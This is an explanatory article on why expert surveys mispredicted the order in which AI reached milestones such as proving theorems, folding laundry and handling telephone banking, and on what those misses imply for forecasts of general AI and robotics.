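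Another explanation is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result, as it can with proofs and programs. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggests in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that this is why AI may struggle with legal reasoning. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately, but there is no quick and accurate way to grade millions of legal arguments.

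Theorems fit this explanation, and so does running, which a simulator can score. History essays don't fit, because AI wrote good ones almost three years early even though no program can reliably grade them. Telephone banking doesn't fit either. In Shi and colleagues' test, the best agents failed about half the requests, even though a program could check the bank's final records automatically. But the survey item also requires that the agent not annoy customers, which those records can't show.

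### Strict standards and missing effort

Perhaps the late tasks have higher standards. If the laundry task had required neatly folded clothes at any speed, AI would probably have met it by now. Reliability is a similar obstacle for telephone banking, because the best voice agents complete about 95% of simple errands but do much worse on unusual requests. In February, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, announced a paper on measuring the "capability-reliability gap" in AI agents.

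But the race and the Putnam set their standards by the best humans alive, and AI met both early. A race or a contest needs only one great performance, while a bank needs a good one on every call. That difference may help explain the running result, but it doesn't explain why AI has met the standard of answering "any" easily searchable question, or why LEGO, which has no speed requirement, is further off than laundry.

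The most likely explanation for Angry Birds is that the labs lost interest. DeepMind stopped playing StarCraft against people in 2019, nobody has run the Atari test at 20 minutes, and few people have worked on LEGO. Running also fits this explanation, because its times fell when companies started to spend heavily on it.

Laundry is the clearest exception. Start-ups have raised billions of dollars for robots that fold clothes. Investment in humanoid robots in general rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI Report's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*. The annual report had predicted that investment would trail off because the robots were expensive and few customers had a proven use for them. Telephone banking is another exception, since many well-funded companies sell voice agents.

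### Moravec's paradox

The most famous explanation comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed this to evolution, since animals have been perfecting sight and movement for about a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, mathematics isn't especially hard, and people find it hard only because they didn't evolve to do it.

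The respondents seem to have assumed the opposite. In 2016 they placed Angry Birds and laundry near the start and theorems at the end, roughly in order of difficulty for people. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Jobs in computing and mathematics were the most common answer, with 91 nominations, ahead of the sciences with 77. AI has since beaten the forecasts by the widest margins in programming and mathematics.

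A forecaster who took Moravec's paradox literally in 2016 would have correctly predicted that AI would master the Putnam before laundry, but would have been wrong about running, which is plainly a mobility task. Perception has also gone better than the paradox implies, since transcription arrived about on time and AI could group pictures of unfamiliar objects two years early. Telephone banking again falls in between, because it involves both hearing a spelled-out name over traffic, which is perception, and following the bank's rules on disputed transactions.

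Narayanan doubts that the paradox is true and argues that nobody has tested it. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers find neither kind interesting. If they discuss only the remaining tasks, human difficulty and machine difficulty will appear to be opposites, whether or not that holds across all tasks.

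The survey is a slightly better test, because its organisers fixed the list in 2016, before anyone knew the outcomes. But they wrote the questions after interviewing machine-learning researchers, so the list, which contains nothing as easy as noughts and crosses, probably has the same bias towards interesting tasks.

Narayanan also warns that the paradox gives people false comfort about robots. Computer vision was a standard example of a task that is easy for people and hard for machines, until deep learning made rapid progress on it around 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec's book came out.

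### Copying and practising

| Explanation | A case that fits | A case that doesn't | Running, early | Telephone banking, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce robot data | Laundry | Angry Birds | Doesn't fit, unless simulation counts as data | Fits only partly |
| Automatic checking | Theorems | History essays | Fits | Mostly doesn't fit |
| Human speed and reliability | Laundry | Putnam | Doesn't fit | Fits |
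| Effort that moved elsewhere | Angry Birds | Laundry | Fits, since investment rose | Doesn't fit |
| Moravec's paradox | Laundry and theorems | Transcription | Doesn't fit | Fits only partly |

None of the five explanations covers every case, but the ones about data and checking cover far more when combined. An AI system can learn a task by copying if people have produced enough examples of the finished work, which is how it learned to write essays and translate. It can also learn by practising if it can make many attempts and a computer can score them, as with running, writing code and proving theorems.

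Folding laundry and assembling LEGO are currently hard to learn through either copying or practice. Demonstrations are expensive, simulations of cloth and loose bricks are only rough, and someone has to clean up after each failed attempt. Angry Birds would be ideal for practice, but no leading lab has put in the effort. A voice agent can learn to talk by copying, but it needs practice to follow the bank's procedures. The best public environment for that practice dates only from this year, and scores on it have doubled since March.

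This account was easy to construct after the results were known, because with five possible explanations for four failures, at least one was bound to fit. It would be more convincing if it correctly predicted future cases. It implies that AI will match telephone operators fairly soon, but that robots will not be able to wire a new house until much later.

### How far to trust the respondents

In his June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander at first found the 2016 forecasts astonishingly accurate, with six tasks early and six late. But the most embarrassing evidence against the researchers comes from the 2022 survey. Its respondents gave a median date of 2027 for poker, which a machine had mastered in 2019. They also put grouping images and writing simple Python in 2025, though Alexander dates both to 2021.

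The survey method can't produce a date in the past, but respondents could have entered zero, as a few did, so this limit doesn't explain an answer of five years. Perhaps respondents saw a task that AI could already do and assumed they had misunderstood it. Alexander tested this explanation with five tasks that, according to his essay, ChatGPT first achieved about three months after the survey. AI had not yet done these tasks when respondents answered, so they could not have seemed like trick questions, but the median answers were still between four and ten years.

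Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded suitable for a hard but not hopeless problem, regardless of when they were asked. The median shift in forecast dates between the 2016 and 2022 surveys was three years. Every date would have moved six years later if respondents had only done this, and none would have moved if they had expected each task by a fixed date.

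Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In Levermore's example of the Top 40 song, respondents asked when the odds would be even gave a median of ten years, but those asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of only 27.5%. The effect varied across the ten tasks Levermore sampled. Asking for probabilities gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

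How analysts combine the answers can matter as much. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the 2016 answers by taking the median of the parameters of the respondents' fitted curves, where the original analysis had averaged the probabilities. This moved the forecast date for beating professional testers at all Atari games from March 2025 to late 2033. DeepMind's program beat the tester on the standard games in 2020, so the forecast was five years too late under the original method and more than thirteen under the new one.

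Small samples add noise to the forecasts. In 2016, Grace and colleagues had between 24 and 52 answers for each task, and fewer than 40 for at least 19 of the 32 tasks. If half of all researchers expected robots to fold laundry by a certain year, the share in a random sample of 30 could easily be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

AI Impacts replies that these numbers are small by design. Random allocation lets the organisers cover more topics, and about 96% of people shown a question answer it. They ask the same thing in several ways so that readers can see how much the answers vary. They also kept finished tasks on the list to make the rounds comparable.

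These are good answers to the charge of bias, but random selection doesn't remove noise, and asking a question in two ways doesn't show which answer is better. AI Impacts concedes that the experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable", but argues that governments have to bet on some view of the future anyway, and that many informed guesses are often better than one person's unstated guess.

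Grace and colleagues note that averages of noisy predictions can be fairly accurate. Averaging works best when people's errors are independent, because errors in opposite directions then cancel. But if nearly everyone underestimates how hard it is to pick up a crumpled shirt, averaging 250 answers preserves the mistake. This fits the record, in which the researchers were about right on how many tasks AI would do, because mistakes in both directions offset each other, but were bad at predicting which ones.

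Researchers can forecast better with more data and shorter horizons. Epoch AI examined predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were less accurate about the wider world, predicting combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for three AI companies, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

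### What the misses imply for general AI

People draw opposite conclusions from the fact that AI proved theorems earlier than forecast but is behind forecast on folding laundry. Some expect physical and open-ended work to hold back full automation for decades. Others think the early successes matter more, because AI that does AI research could speed up everything else, including robotics.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, holds the slower view and has argued publicly that general AI is several decades away. Narayanan agrees about open-ended work but thinks a breakthrough in robots could come at any time. *AI 2027* describes a faster scenario, in which automated AI research causes a surge in capabilities. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, had a median date of around 2031 when Epoch AI compared these views.

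Erdil and Lifland disagree about what high test scores mean for real work, but not necessarily about how fast scores will rise, so their dispute is hard to settle with benchmarks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected it later.

In all three rounds of ESPAI, the median respondent gave roughly even odds to the argument that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research. Respondents' forecasts gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but that they could do every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ, but one suggestion is that people think of physical work when they hear "occupations" and not when they hear "tasks". If so, much of the 69-year gap reflects how long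 respondents expect robots to take to master physical work.

Recent forecasts for robots are cautious. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism, expects a general-purpose humanoid for household chores to take about another decade, according to the forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The consultancy Forrester predicted in Business Reporter's *2026 manufacturers double down on basics and plan for the future* that only a few humanoids would earn money doing useful work this year.

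The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project that regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records). In late 2025, its experts gave a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The forum post argues that even the panel's slow scenario is too optimistic, because that scenario assumes more capable household robots than Jonas does.

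Physical work can't be the whole reason for long timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines general AI by non-physical work alone, as a system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all their desk tasks at a reasonable cost. This spring, the median expert on the panel thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and gave 2050 as the date if so. That is no earlier than the 2047 forecast in the 2023 survey for machines that can do everything, including robotics, so these experts must expect desk work itself to be hard to automate.

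The panel may be repeating the mistake the survey respondents made about mathematics. It expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. In May, METR found that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of just over three hours with that reliability. If that task length has been doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's measure at 50% reliability has, it passed eight hours in about October.

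*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from an earlier wave of the panel, was designed to examine the mechanism behind the faster view, in which AI improves the process of building AI. How much this would help robotics depends on how much of the work has to take place in the physical world. If AI makes everything else k times faster but a share f of the original time goes on physical trials that nobody can hurry, progress speeds up by a factor of

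1 / [f + (1 − f)/k]

If physical trials take half the time and everything else becomes 10 times faster (k = 10), the overall speed-up is only 1.8 times. If the trials take a tenth of the time, it is 5.3 times. Nobody knows the real share, and AI research could itself reduce it, for instance by replacing more of the practice on real robots with simulation.

The 2023 respondents gave another reason to doubt the faster view. They thought that halving researcher effort over the previous decade would have slowed AI progress less than halving the fall in the price of computing. If they were right, adding many automated researchers would help less than the faster view assumes, at least until those researchers also made computing cheaper.

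So far there is much more evidence that AI can do research than that its research makes robots faster. The fastest running robots achieved their times mostly through engineering and investment. Robots folded clothes barely faster in early 2026 than in 2022, even though in that time AI went from writing short programs to finishing tasks that take a skilled person most of a day.
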